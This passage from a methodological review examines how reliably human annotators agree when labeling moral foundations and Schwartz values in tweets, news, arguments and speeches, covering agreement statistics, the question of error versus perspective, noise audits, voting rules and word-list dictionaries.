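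The comparison with random highlighting shows only that this agreement is above chance, not that it is "acceptable", as Weber and colleagues call it. With tens of thousands of highlights, even slight agreement will be clearly distinguishable from chance. Even for fairness, which had the best result at 35%, about two thirds of the highlights more closely resembled those for some other foundation. Among the online participants, care highlights were closest to purity highlights as often as to other care highlights.

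These percentages also can't be compared with the kappas from the first four studies. The researchers had assigned each article a foundation, so the annotators never had to decide which one it expressed. Two annotators could also highlight different sentences and still produce a match if the sentences shared enough words. In the fifth study, the 20 articles were also ones on which earlier annotators had agreed relatively well. Putting the 35% through the kappa formula anyway, with chance agreement at 20%, gives (.35 − .20) / (1 − .20), or about .19, which is no better than the seminar students' kappas.

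### Did conferring inflate the earlier figures?

Weber and colleagues suspect that earlier teams found higher agreement because their annotators were not independent. Members of a research team may talk during training, or even during labeling, and so adapt to each other and to the results their colleagues expect. Some teams also revise their instructions and repeat the reliability tests until they pass. Weber and colleagues trained and tested annotators through a website to prevent this, which they believe is a major reason for their low agreement figures.

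Conferring could raise kappa this much. If annotators settle a share s of their disagreements before anyone calculates kappa, and the label frequencies hardly change, then kappa rises from κ to 1 − (1 − s)(1 − κ). To get from .20, the best average for the main foundation, to .73, the bottom of the range that Weber and colleagues give for earlier work, a team would have to settle about two thirds of its disagreements. It could do that by discussing every disputed passage. If it discussed only practice examples, it would have to change how its members read new passages, and such training can achieve little, as it did for the seminar students who met for it every week.

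Many of the earlier studies also differed from Weber and colleagues' in using television episodes, film plots or interviews, where moral conflict is easier to see than in political reporting. In the most comparable study listed, seven people rated 232 newspaper articles and reached an alpha of .73, but they rated how strongly each article drew on each foundation and didn't have to choose a main one. The film-plot study counts somewhat against the conferring theory, because its two annotators were also authors of the paper and still reached only .68.

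Agreement can depend heavily on what people are asked to judge, even when the annotators are the same. In *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of moral attitudes toward canceling, alpha was .50 when annotators labeled stance but .22 when they judged acceptability. These are not labels of moral foundations, but the gap suggests that whether annotators conferred may not fully explain a difference in agreement between two studies.

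*The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (Cao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) provides another partial test of agreement, using 25,671 posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. Three trained undergraduates labeled the posts and discussed any disagreements until they reached a consensus. The researchers kept only the most important label for each post.

| Weibo topic | Kappa | PABAK |
|---|---|---|
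| Protecting animals | .92 | .90 |
| Volunteers | .87 | .91 |
| Hangzhou Asian Games | .69 | .74 |
| Real estate | .61 | .75 |
| Meeting of Chinese and US leaders | .56 | .70 |
| Voluntary army | .49 | .73 |
| People's livelihood | .45 | .50 |

Even the lowest of these kappas is above .38, the highest overall figure for any topic in the Twitter corpus. Higher agreement would be expected if the annotators conferred, but a kappa of .45 shows that plenty of disagreement remained when Cao and colleagues calculated it. If the annotators had settled everything first, all seven figures should be close to 1. Cao and colleagues attribute the high figures to explicitly moral topics, such as animal protection. Recording one label per post may also have raised agreement, since it removes disagreements about secondary values.

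Conferring probably explains some of the gap between the older and newer figures, but we don't know how much, because Weber and colleagues never compared annotators who conferred with annotators who didn't. That comparison would require randomly assigning people to the two kinds of team and giving both the same articles and instructions. Until someone does this, it is safest to treat a high kappa from a small team that conferred as a measure of how well that team could agree, not of how well a new team would reproduce its labels.

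### The easiest and hardest foundations

In tweets and news articles, people agree best on care and fairness and worst on authority and purity. In the Twitter corpus, the average kappa for each foundation's virtue and vice is .32 for fairness, .31 for care, .24 for loyalty, .21 for authority and .20 for purity. Ren and colleagues' alphas follow the same pattern, as does the agreement between the two seminar students. We can't tell whether the pattern holds in the Chinese Weibo corpus, because Cao and colleagues report agreement by topic and not by foundation. We can't tell for German manifestos either, because Rehbein and colleagues' agreement figure is for types of moral label and not for separate foundations.

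Which foundations people agree on most varies between studies. In one of the older studies that Weber and colleagues list, two people rated 128 interviews about religion, and alpha was highest for purity (.86) and lowest for fairness (.76). Purity is probably much easier to recognize when people talk openly about sin and holiness than when it is a hint of disgust in a tweet about a hurricane.

Ren and colleagues suggest that people agree more on care and fairness because people across the political spectrum endorse them, while fewer endorse authority, loyalty and purity. The scores of the 13 Twitter annotators who answered the moral questionnaire fit this explanation. On a scale from 0 to 5, they averaged 3.67 for care and 3.55 for fairness, but only 1.96 for authority, 1.86 for loyalty and 1.46 for purity. They may have had trouble recognizing concerns they didn't share. But only two of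 the 13 placed themselves on the conservative side, so the corpus can't show whether people who care more about purity would also agree more about where it appears.

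## How well do people agree on Schwartz values?

Agreement on Schwartz values also tends to fall below an alpha of .667. Crowd workers who labeled short arguments reached .49, higher than most results for moral foundations. Annotators of social media posts and parliamentary speeches agreed much less, but they answered different questions.

### Values behind arguments

For *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022) collected 5,270 short arguments, most of which crowd workers had written about controversial topics. Annotators imagined someone making each argument and answered a yes/no question about each of 54 values, such as whether the person might justify the argument by saying that it is good to have privacy. The 54 values subdivide Touché's 20 categories. For example, "be just", "have equality" and "have a world at peace" belong to universalism–concern.

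After a trial of three tasks, Kiesel and colleagues chose 27 annotators for most of the work. At least three people labeled each argument, taking an average of 2 minutes and 40 seconds, or about three seconds per question. The researchers told annotators that one to five values were typical and asked them to avoid marking more than ten. This probably raised agreement by discouraging annotators from answering yes to nearly every question.

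The average alpha for a single value was .49. Each value applied, on average, to only about 8% of arguments in the test data, so when one annotator marked a value as present, a second would agree a little more than half the time. Kiesel and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the difficulty of judging 54 values at once. Annotators sometimes confused values even with descriptions of them.

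The 2023 Touché competition used a larger version of this dataset. In *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2024) added 4,780 arguments and rehired 13 of the 27 annotators. The new texts included comments from a European citizens' forum, *New York Times* editorials and the Nahj al-Balagha, a collection of Islamic sermons and sayings. Alpha was only .41, although the annotators had done the task before.

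Harder texts may partly explain the drop, but about 69% of the new arguments came from the same sources as the old ones. If alpha on those arguments had stayed at .49, it would have to be roughly .23 on the rest to bring the total down to .41. The drop may also be larger than it looks, because Mirzakhmedova and colleagues describe .41 as the "overall" agreement, which may mean that they pooled the judgments on all 54 values. A pooled alpha is usually higher than an average of separate alphas because it also counts agreement that some values, such as justice, come up more often than others, such as tidiness.

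The competition's reference labels don't show these disagreements. A program merged the three annotators' answers into one set of labels, and one of the researchers reviewed 727 arguments on which the annotators had disagreed. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) went back to the original answers. One argument in favor of a multi-party political system was that it "would bring many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". One annotator saw universalism in this, perhaps because more parties give more people a chance. Another saw achievement and personal security, perhaps because more parties solve problems better. Universalism and achievement lie on opposing sides of Schwartz's circle, so the annotators weren't just disagreeing about which of two similar values applied.

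Homayounirad and colleagues also compared eight common categories by how often annotators gave different answers. They describe achievement as one of the more subjective categories and benevolence–dependability as one of the less subjective. This difference in disagreement can't show that achievement is harder to recognize, because achievement is also more common. Touché's results imply that it applies to about 26% of the competition's test arguments, against 10% for dependability. Two annotators who ignored the text and said yes at random at those rates would disagree on 38% of arguments about achievement and 19% about dependability.

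### Do broader labels help?

Merging values tends to raise agreement, just as splitting fairness tends to lower it. If one annotator marks "be just" and another marks "have equality", they disagree about two of the 54 values but agree on universalism–concern, one of the 20 categories. Kiesel and colleagues also group the categories into four higher-order values, such as openness to change, and into two even broader pairs, personal versus social focus and growth versus self-protection.

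A broad label applies to an argument whenever any value under it does, so the broadest labels apply to almost every argument. The table uses the average base rates in Kiesel and colleagues' American test data. The last column gives the kappa two annotators would have if they agreed on 90% of arguments at every level.

| Level | Number of labels | Average base rate | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa at 90% agreement |
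|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 54 | 8% | 85% | .32 |
| Categories | 20 | 18% | 70% | .66 |
| Higher-order values | 4 | 60% | 52% | .79 |
| Personal or social focus | 2 | 85% | 75% | .61 |
| Growth or self-protection | 2 | 92% | 85% | .32 |

At the broadest level, where the labels are personal focus and social focus, annotators would probably agree on more than 90% of arguments, but mainly because they would nearly always apply both labels. Most arguments have both, so the labels hardly distinguish one argument from another. The 20 categories and the four higher-order values are more promising because they vary from text to text but are broad enough that annotators who confuse similar values can still choose the same label.

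### Do experts agree more?

The 2024 competition used experts instead of crowd workers. Scharfbillig, Reitis‑Münstermann and colleagues (*ValuesML*, 2026) recruited 66 annotators with research experience in values to label news articles and political manifestos in nine languages. Another 21 experts, the curators, reviewed the texts and resolved disagreements. Yeste and Rosso used the resulting corpus of about 74,000 sentences.

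Scharfbillig and colleagues didn't choose experts mainly to raise agreement. Citing earlier research, they write that experts' judgments follow the theory more closely than non-experts' do, but that experts' alphas are typically only about .10 higher. If experts had this advantage over the crowd workers who labeled arguments, their alphas would be about .5 to .6, still below .667.

A label may also mean different things in different languages, despite the curators' decisions. Touché (2024) lists differences between the language teams' annotations among the data's challenges. Because each team worked on texts in its own language, a higher rate of tradition in one language could reflect that country's politics or the team's habits. The problem is worst for rare values such as humility, which appears in 0.2% of sentences, or about 150 across all nine languages, compared with 8.6% for societal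 security. A single team with an unusual idea of humility could strongly affect what a program learns from those examples.

### Posts on X

The largest test with ordinary readers is *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the social media study. In it, 1,079 Americans rated 5,211 posts from X on the 19 refined values, from 0 (not reflected at all) to 6 (strongly reflected). A median of six people rated each post.

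The posts came from the feeds of 281 X users who installed a browser extension. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI language model, removed more than a third of them as too hard to understand, then removed sexual and violent content and rated the rest on all 19 values. For each user and value, the researchers looked for a post that GPT-4o had rated at least 4, so that rare values would appear often enough. The selected posts should therefore be clearer and richer in values than those in an ordinary feed.

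For 18 of the 19 values, people gave higher ratings to the posts GPT-4o had selected for that value than to other posts. The difference was large for nature (3.08 against 0.47), small for personal security (0.63 against 0.21), and not significant for humility (1.43 against 1.35). GPT-4o's selection therefore gave the raters some clear cases of nature but few, if any, of humility.

Before they started, participants practiced on four invented posts and couldn't continue until they found the right answers. They then took a test on four posts that clearly did or didn't express the values "self-directed action" or "face". Anyone with fewer than two correct answers had to leave. The test was easy to pass, since someone guessing on four yes/no questions would pass 69% of the time. It also covered only two of the 19 values.

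In the main task, annotators moved from broad groups of values to specific ones in three steps. They first decided whether a post emphasized outcomes for oneself or outcomes for others and established institutions. A post counted as reflecting a value whether it supported or opposed that value, so an attack on tradition and a defense of it could both score 6 for tradition.

The average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was .201, and it was .260 between one person's ratings and the rounded average of everyone else's. Epstein and colleagues regard such figures as a lower bound on real agreement, because rank correlation handles posts with mostly zero ratings badly and a one-point change can move a value past many others in the ranking.

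These are good reasons to think that .201 is too low for posts with little value content, but it isn't a lower bound in general. In the three-step task, two raters who choose the same group share many zeros, which raises their correlation. Suppose both choose the same six values, rate them 1 to 6 in random order, and leave the other 13 at 0. Their rank correlation would average about .95, even though they agree on the order of the six only by chance. An average of .201 therefore suggests that people often disagreed about the broad group as well, or marked only one or two values each and chose different ones.

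Participants could also explain their ratings. One post described a football player who publicly thanked a fourth-grade teacher. One participant saw dependability and caring in it, because "it's important to thank those who inspire us", and another read it as a story about the player's success. In a second case, one person judged the act of posting about a magnetic storm and thought it showed care for others, since it passed on useful information. Another person judged the event itself, the northern lights, and saw humility and appreciation of nature.

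Readers' own values may influence which values they see in a post. For 8 of the 19 values, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it: dominance, resources, achievement, stimulation, both kinds of self-direction, and both kinds of security. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their values onto what they read. But they also found many significant links between holding one value and seeing a different one, which simple projection doesn't predict. Some of these links could arise because some people give higher ratings to everything.

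### Why a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other

Epstein and colleagues compared the raters with three versions of GPT-4o. The first was the model as released. They fine-tuned the second (trained it further) on the average ratings of 600 posts on which people had agreed relatively well. The third combined the fine-tuned model's ratings with each person's answers to 25 calibration questions, which the researchers had built from the posts and values that 51 people had disagreed on most in an earlier test. One question was how strongly "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects hedonism.

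| One person's ratings compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o as released | .165 |
| Another person | .201 |
| The average of the other raters | .260 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | .294 |
| Personalized model | .334 |

A model can beat a second human rater without understanding values better than people do, because the second rater's scores include personal quirks and mistakes that a model trained on averages mostly leaves out. Averaging the other raters' scores also reduces these errors, but with about five other raters per post, the average is still noisy. Rounding it to whole numbers also discards information about which of the weaker values ranked higher.

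Personalization improved the correlation by .040, less than half of the fine-tuned model's .093 advantage over another person. So at least some of the disagreement is stable enough to predict from 25 answers. The rest could come from carelessness or from differences in how people read the text that these questions don't detect.

### Choosing from 67 values

*Agree to Disagree*, by Pretnar Žagar, describes a Helsinki-based project to study values in parliamentary speeches about AI. Schwartz's list lacked some values the researchers needed, such as trustworthiness and privacy, so they drew up their own list of 67 from their discussions, academic literature and social media. Colleagues then labeled the sentences that mentioned AI in 140 speeches, 20 for each of seven languages or language varieties. They could assign up to three values, write "none" or ask for more context.

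Only the Finnish and Slovenian speeches had more than one annotator, so the agreement figures come from 40 speeches. Pretnar Žagar calls the results "abysmal". Cohen's kappa for the Finnish speeches was above .2, and every other measure showed poor agreement.

Pretnar Žagar suggests four reasons for the low scores. The first is the length of the list, which can't explain the low scores by itself. There are 50,184 ways to choose up to three values from 67, so two people choosing at random would almost never match exactly, but the measures also counted partial matches and two of them correct for chance. The second, more convincing reason is that the list contained near-synonyms such as compassion and empathy, so people who read a speech the same way could still choose different words.

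The other two reasons have to do with the instructions. One annotator declined to assign a value to 7 of the 20 speeches, while another found values in most of those seven. Annotators also disagreed about whose values to record. In one speech, the British politician Kemi Badenoch said that some colleagues see driverless cars as a threat to their hobby, but that people like her hate driving and would rather spend the time on something else. An annotator might label only Badenoch's values, such as efficiency and convenience, or add the autonomy and safety that her colleagues might defend. Both sides could also claim independence, since the colleagues would not rely on AI and Badenoch would not have to drive.

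### How much depends on the task?

*MAVEN* (2026), a framework for evaluating values in posts with text and images, has the highest agreement, but it doesn't use Schwartz's values. Eight annotators scored 600 items from −2 to 2 on six broad dimensions, including peace, equity and justice, using a rubric that broke the dimensions down into more specific indicators.

| Study | Text | Task | Agreement |
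|---|---|---|---|
| Kiesel and colleagues | Short arguments | 54 yes/no questions | Alpha .49 |
| Mirzakhmedova and colleagues | Arguments from more varied sources | 54 yes/no questions | Alpha .41 |
| Epstein and colleagues | Posts on X | 19 ratings, in steps | Rank correlation .20 |
| Pretnar Žagar | Sentences from speeches | Up to 3 of 67 values | Kappa above .2 (Finnish only) |
| *MAVEN* | Posts with images | 6 scores, with a rubric | Kappa .76 to .88 |

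The rank correlation isn't on the same scale as the other figures, and no two of these teams gave the same texts to the same people. Still, the studies provide evidence on some of the possible causes.

The number of labels matters less than one might expect. Kiesel and colleagues' annotators judged almost three times as many values as Epstein and colleagues' raters, but they had to consider every value for every argument, whereas someone who picks from a list of 67 can forget one.

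Limiting the number of choices can lower agreement more. Suppose two annotators see the same six values in a speech, but each may record only three. If they choose at random among the six, they will share 1.5 values on average, so only half of their labels will match even though they read the speech identically. This is an extreme case, since people usually have some idea of which values matter most. When Weber and colleagues let annotators of news articles name a second moral foundation, agreement hardly improved.

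The type of text probably explains much of the difference in agreement between arguments and posts. Kiesel and colleagues' annotators knew the conclusion, the side the person took and the reason, and only had to decide which values would justify it. A reader of a post about a storm has to decide what the author is trying to do before considering values.

Epstein and colleagues' results show that preselecting texts does not guarantee high agreement. The rubric in *MAVEN* may have been more effective because it defined in advance what counts as support for each dimension. But the same eight annotators had apparently worked on the benchmark before, so their high kappas may partly reflect shared habits. A new team using the same rubric might not reach .76.

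Agreement seems to depend less on which value is labeled than on the study's design. Within *MAVEN*, kappa ranged from .757 for justice to .878 for development, a much smaller difference than that between *MAVEN* and the 54-value datasets.

### Nature, humility and caring

Some values are nevertheless easier to recognize than others. Epstein and colleagues report how far individual ratings were from the average of the other raters. The distance was smallest for personal security, at 0.41 points, but people rarely saw it, so anyone who always answered 0 would have been close to the average. Nature is a better example of an easy value. People gave it high ratings in posts where GPT-4o had identified it and low ratings in other posts, and their average distance from the other raters was only 0.74. The distance was 1.62 for humility, which people saw about equally in both sets of posts.

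The 2023 competition had similar results. The winning program's labels for nature had a positive agreement of 84% with Touché's reference labels, compared with 19% for humility and 41% for tolerance. Nature was slightly rarer than tolerance in the test data, so its high score isn't due to frequency. A text about nature usually mentions forests, animals or pollution, whereas humility means recognizing one's insignificance, which readers mostly have to infer.

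Caring, the closest of the 19 values to everyday compassion, had the same average distance as humility, 1.62 points. Universalism–concern, which includes justice, had 1.39, and the two kinds of self-direction, which correspond to autonomy, had about 1.1. People may have disagreed more about caring partly because they gave it higher ratings, which leaves more room to differ. Schwartz also limits caring to one's own group, and readers can disagree about who belongs to it. In one post that divided raters over caring, a politician announced a law giving Korean American veterans of the Vietnam War access to health care. Whether that counts as caring depends on whether the reader considers the veterans the politician's own people.

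## Is disagreement between annotators error or a difference of perspective?

When two annotators label a passage differently, one of them may have made a mistake, or both may have read it reasonably. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues, 2022) gives likely examples of each from the Twitter corpus. Some annotators labeled the slogan "no justice, no peace" as degradation or nonmoral, labels that Mokhberian and colleagues consider unrelated to the tweet. Another tweet about the death of Freddie Gray reads "I couldn't be happier with arrests of those 6 officers". They think its labels depend on whether the annotator supports the police.

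The single-truth view is that each passage has a best set of labels, and disagreement is noise that training, clearer rules and voting should reduce. Perspectivism is the view that readers can legitimately see different values in the same passage, so voting discards information. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that ignoring this variation causes problems at every stage of building a language model, from the data to the evaluation. Perspectivists can still accept that some labels are mistakes.

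Whether disagreement is better seen as error or as a difference of perspective depends partly on what the labels are for. If they are meant to record each reader's impression, as in Epstein and colleagues' work, readers can go wrong only by misunderstanding the value or answering carelessly. If they are meant to record which values a passage endorses, the text will support some readings better than others.

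The two views also make different predictions.

| Test | If disagreement is error | If it is a difference of perspective |
|---|---|---|
| The same person labels a passage again | The label often changes | The label usually stays the same |
| People with similar values label the same passages | They agree no more than other people do | They agree more |
| Researchers look at which texts divide annotators | Slips occur anywhere, and confusion occurs on unclear texts | Disagreement gathers on contested subjects |

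None of these tests is decisive. An annotator who has misunderstood a definition will make the same mistake twice, and one who finds two readings equally plausible may switch between them.

### Do people repeat their own labels?

Researchers rarely check how well annotators agree with themselves. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found only 56 that reported this. More than half of those were about machine translation, and the other fields the review names don't include moral foundations or Schwartz values, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of labeling.

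Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowd workers label 200 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, then label them again two weeks later. The items came from four tasks, including judging whether a post is offensive and whether one sentence follows from another. Two workers gave the same label 66.7% of the time, and a single worker repeated their own label only 74.2% of the time.

These figures allow a rough division of the disagreement. For a yes/no label, let p be the chance that a particular person says yes to a particular item on any given day. Averaged over people and items:

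disagreement between people = disagreement with oneself + 2 × variance of p

The variance here measures how much p differs between people who judge the same item. Disagreement between people was 33.3% and disagreement with oneself was 25.8%, so stable differences between people account for 7.5 points, or a little under a quarter of the disagreement between people. The rest is inconsistency that would remain even if everyone had the same outlook. Stable differences accounted for 34% of the disagreement when people judged whether one sentence follows from another, but only 19% when they judged offensiveness, which is the opposite of what we would expect if these differences came mainly from people's moral or political views.

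*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to value labeling. Its 25 annotators looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues. Each person labeled 30 dialogues twice, with two weeks of other labeling in between. Alpha was .44 between a person's first and second labels, and about .32 between different people. The same calculation puts the stable share of disagreement at about 18%, although the estimate is rougher here because alpha corrects for chance.

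People kept 65% of their labels on average. They kept about 75% of their labels for flattery and showing disappointment, which are easy to point to in a text, but only 41% for "liking", which is more abstract. If the same is true of values, labels for humility should be less stable than labels for nature.

Some of these changes were probably improvements. Annotators often replaced "liking" with a more specific technique. A language model given 30 dialogues with second-round labels also did slightly better on other dialogues than one given the first-round labels (.536 against .521 on a measure of overlap). So the annotators may have been learning the task, which fits the single-truth view.

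In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators rated how subjective texts were. On a subset chosen partly for large disagreements, the first-round correlations between annotators were no stronger than .24. When two of them rated these texts again, their ratings correlated at .68, and each agreed more with the other than with their own earlier ratings. Fixed differences in perspective can't easily explain this change. But texts chosen for unusually large disagreements tend to show smaller ones when rated again, so the annotators may have converged less than the correlations suggest.

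### Does disagreement follow the annotators?

The traits that researchers have measured predict little of the disagreement. In Weber and colleagues' news studies, annotators with similar political and moral views agreed only slightly more than others. In *That is Unacceptable*, 57 annotators filled in a moral foundations questionnaire before judging YouTube comments about celebrity scandals. The researchers divided them into a group of 41 and a group of 16 who cared more about loyalty, authority and purity. Both groups rated the comments 2.03 on average, on an unacceptability scale from 1 to 4. Among individual celebrities, the groups' average ratings differed most for Ellen DeGeneres, by 0.22 points. The researchers conclude that people's morality affects their judgments of particular events, but differences this small could also arise because annotators judged different samples of comments.

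Annotators can still differ in stable ways that questionnaires miss. Ren and colleagues tested this by training models to predict how each of the 23 annotators in the Twitter corpus would label a tweet. For each moral foundation, the language model BERT converted the tweet into scores for the labels virtue, vice and absent. One version then added three numbers for each annotator, one for that person's leaning toward each label. A more flexible version gave each annotator a separate set of 771 numbers for interpreting the text.

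Each tweet's labels were either all in the training data or all in the test data, so the models couldn't copy another annotator's answer. Ren and colleagues scored the models by macro F1, which here is the positive agreement between predicted and actual labels, averaged over virtue, vice and absent.

| Model | Numbers per annotator | Macro F1 on individual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0 | 62.6 |
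| Text and the annotator's leanings | 3 | 66.8 |
| Text and the annotator's own weights | 771 | 72.8 |

The most flexible model improved on the text-only model by 16.6 points for purity and 14.0 for authority, but by only 7.7 for care and 5.2 for fairness. Information about the annotator therefore helps most on two of the foundations where people agree least.

Ren and colleagues conclude that a model can learn annotators' disagreement and that it isn't just noise. They are right that much of it is systematic, but a systematic difference isn't necessarily a legitimate perspective. A model can predict the labels of an annotator who has misunderstood "authority" just as well as those of one who cares deeply about it. When Ren and colleagues replaced the three learned numbers with a measure of how often each annotator used each label, the model did about as well. Much of its improvement may therefore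 come from differences in how readily annotators mark values. Separate groups of annotators also labeled different tweets, so some apparent personal habits may instead reflect the tweets' topics.

The most flexible model was substantially worse than the text-only model at predicting labels that combined several annotators' answers. To get a combined prediction, Ren and colleagues averaged the model's predictions for all 23 annotators, including those who had never labeled tweets on that topic.

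### Which texts divide annotators?

Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, looked for text features associated with disagreement between annotators. They used the Twitter corpus, the Reddit corpus and about 9,000 arguments from Touché. For each label they calculated entropy, which is 0 when all annotators agree and 1 when they split evenly, and averaged it over the labels. The table shows how much of the variation in this average each group of features explained.

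| Features | Arguments | Reddit | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity, such as length and long words | 2.0% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Emotion and sentiment | 0.9% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| Value words and names | none | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| Irony and storytelling | 0.04% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Total | 2.9% | 9.7% | 18.0% |

Annotators disagreed more on texts with more sentences. In the moral foundations data, they disagreed more on texts that used irony and less on texts that told a story. Mentions of people and places were associated with more disagreement on Reddit but less on Twitter, where a name may be enough to make the moral point of a short message clear.

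These results fit the idea that unclear texts cause disagreement, but they may also reflect how common moral content is in the texts. Entropy is zero when nobody sees a value in a text, so anything that makes moral content more common also tends to raise entropy. A longer text may divide annotators more because it is harder to understand, or because it can express more values.

Falk and Lapesa also tested whether a model is uncertain about the same texts that annotators disagree on. They trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, either on majority labels or on the share of annotators who chose each label. Training on shares raised the correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement from .16 to .25 for arguments, from .29 to .41 for Reddit and from .51 to .54 for Twitter. It also lowered the model's F1 against the majority labels, by less than two points in each dataset.

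A model given only the text can thus partly predict where people will disagree, which would be much harder if the disagreements were careless slips. But we can't tell from the prediction whether annotators disagree because a text is badly written or because it touches on something they see differently. Even on Twitter, the linguistic features left 82% of the variation in disagreement unexplained.

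### Noise audits

Mokhberian and colleagues started from the single-truth view and tried to find and remove noisy labels. They used the Twitter and Reddit corpora and the highlighted news articles from Weber and colleagues' sixth study. Their first method removes whole texts whose labels have high entropy, which they calculate from each label's share of the text's labels.

This measure is flawed for texts that can have several labels. Suppose four annotators all mark a tweet as harm, cheating and betrayal. They agree completely, but each label has a share of one third, so entropy is ln 3, or 1.10. If two annotators mark only harm and the other two mark only care, entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. The audit would therefore remove the tweet with full agreement before the tweet with a split. Falk and Lapesa avoid this problem by calculating entropy separately for each label.

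The second method removes single labels instead of whole texts. A language model places texts with similar meanings close together, and each label gets a silhouette coefficient:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here *a* is the text's average distance from other texts with the same label, and *b* is its average distance from texts with the closest other label. If a text labeled purity is on average 0.8 from other purity texts but 0.6 from care texts, the coefficient is −0.25, and the purity label is a candidate for removal.

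Mokhberian and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on the remaining data. Removing labels with low silhouettes improved its performance on all three datasets, while removing data at random did not. Removing texts with high entropy helped on Twitter, helped slightly on Reddit and didn't help on news, where many passages had only one highlight and therefore zero entropy.

However, Mokhberian and colleagues removed the noisy labels before they split the data into training and test sets. This also made the test easier, and the comparison with random removal doesn't correct for that. The improvement may be partly due to models doing better on texts with predictable labels. The silhouette method also can't distinguish a mistake from a minority view, since both produce labels that differ from those on similar texts. Mokhberian and colleagues recognize that filtering could remove the views of particular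 groups, and suggest balancing the removals across groups.

### Voting rules change how common a value looks

Even researchers who keep every text usually have to combine several annotators' answers into one label. Their rule for doing so can change the results. Suppose four annotators label 20 passages for compassion and justice, with these invented results:

| Annotators who marked the value | Passages, compassion | Passages, justice |
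|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 14 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |

The average annotator marked compassion in 20% of passages and justice in 21%. The base rates of the combined labels are very different.

| Rule | Compassion | Justice |
|---|---|---|
| Any annotator | 45% | 30% |
| At least half | 20% | 25% |
| Strict majority | 10% | 20% |

Compassion is 1.5 times as common as justice under the first rule but half as common under the last rule. The "any annotator" rule makes sense if annotators mostly miss values, as Nguyen and colleagues assumed, and a strict majority makes sense if they mostly see values that aren't there.

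Hoover and colleagues call a label a majority label if at least half of a tweet's annotators chose it, so two out of four is enough. In the five topics with more than one such label, ties made up 52% to 70% of the majority labels given by an even number of annotators. Their counts can also be used to calculate how many of all the moral labels would disappear if more than half of the annotators had to agree.

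| Topic | Majority labels from an even number of annotators | Ties among these | All majority labels | Lost under a strict majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Lives Matter | 162 | 52% | 3,033 | 3% |
| Baltimore protests | 311 | 70% | 2,403 | 9% |
| Black Lives Matter | 349 | 54% | 4,321 | 4% |
| 2016 election | 2,979 | 61% | 3,382 | 53% |
| #MeToo | 2,533 | 63% | 4,806 | 33% |

More than half of the moral labels on the election tweets thus depend on counting a tie as a yes. The loss is so uneven because most election tweets had four annotators, who can tie, whereas most All Lives Matter tweets had three and most Black Lives Matter tweets had five. Suppose 30% of all annotators would mark a tweet as purity. The chance that at least half of the tweet's annotators mark it is 22% with three annotators, 35% with four and 16% with five. Purity could therefore look twice as common in the election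 tweets as in the Black Lives Matter tweets even if annotators were equally likely to see it in both.

Majority voting also represents some annotators much better than others. Falk and Lapesa compared the majority labels with each person's own labels and found F1 scores from .49 to .75 on Twitter, .62 to .83 on Reddit and .63 to .99 for arguments. A low score could come from a careless annotator or from one with an unusual but consistent outlook.

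### What would separate error from perspective?

The single-truth view probably explains more of the disagreement on any one passage. In the two repeat-labeling studies that allow the calculation, roughly four fifths of the disagreement was inconsistency that people also showed when they relabeled the same text. Averaging over more annotators reduces this part, whether it comes from inattention or from texts that could be read either way. Perspectivism is a more plausible explanation for the stable remainder, which is large enough for Ren and colleagues' models to predict. But that remainder also includes the effects of misunderstood definitions and different thresholds for saying yes. Nobody seems to have measured either part for value labels.

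Outside judges probably can't tell these causes apart by reading the texts. Abercrombie and colleagues asked two researchers to classify items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and the kappas between the two ranged from .02 to .47 across the four tasks. Even after the researchers resolved their disagreements, their classifications had no significant relationship to how well annotators agreed with each other or with themselves.

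A better study would have people with varied politics and values label the same passages twice, several weeks apart. Whenever an annotator gave the same minority label both times, the researchers would show that person the definition of the value and another annotator's reasons for disagreeing. A label the annotator then withdrew was probably an error, while one the annotator kept and could defend under the definition would be evidence of a difference in perspective, especially if people with similar values defended the same reading on new topics.

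## Can lists of words measure values in text?

Counting value words is perfectly reliable but much less valid. Word lists can detect explicit moral language, such as a sermon about compassion. But on political texts, different lists for the same values can give almost unrelated scores, and researchers may get opposite results depending on which list they use.

### How the dictionaries work

Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek published the original Moral Foundations Dictionary in 2009. They drew 295 words and word stems from thesauruses and their own discussions, and assigned each to the virtue or vice side of a foundation. For example, the stem "tradition" also matches "traditional", and both count toward authority. To score a text, a program divides the number of matching words by the total number of words.

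The second version, from 2019, works the same way but has 2,103 entries, or about 210 for each virtue or vice. Jeremy Frimer and colleagues chose new seed words, then extended the lists with a program that finds words of similar meaning.

The extended dictionary, from 2021, has 3,270 words with weights. The weights come from the news articles that crowd workers highlighted, each for one assigned foundation, in Weber and colleagues' sixth study:

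weight = times annotators highlighted the word for a foundation / times annotators assigned to that foundation saw it

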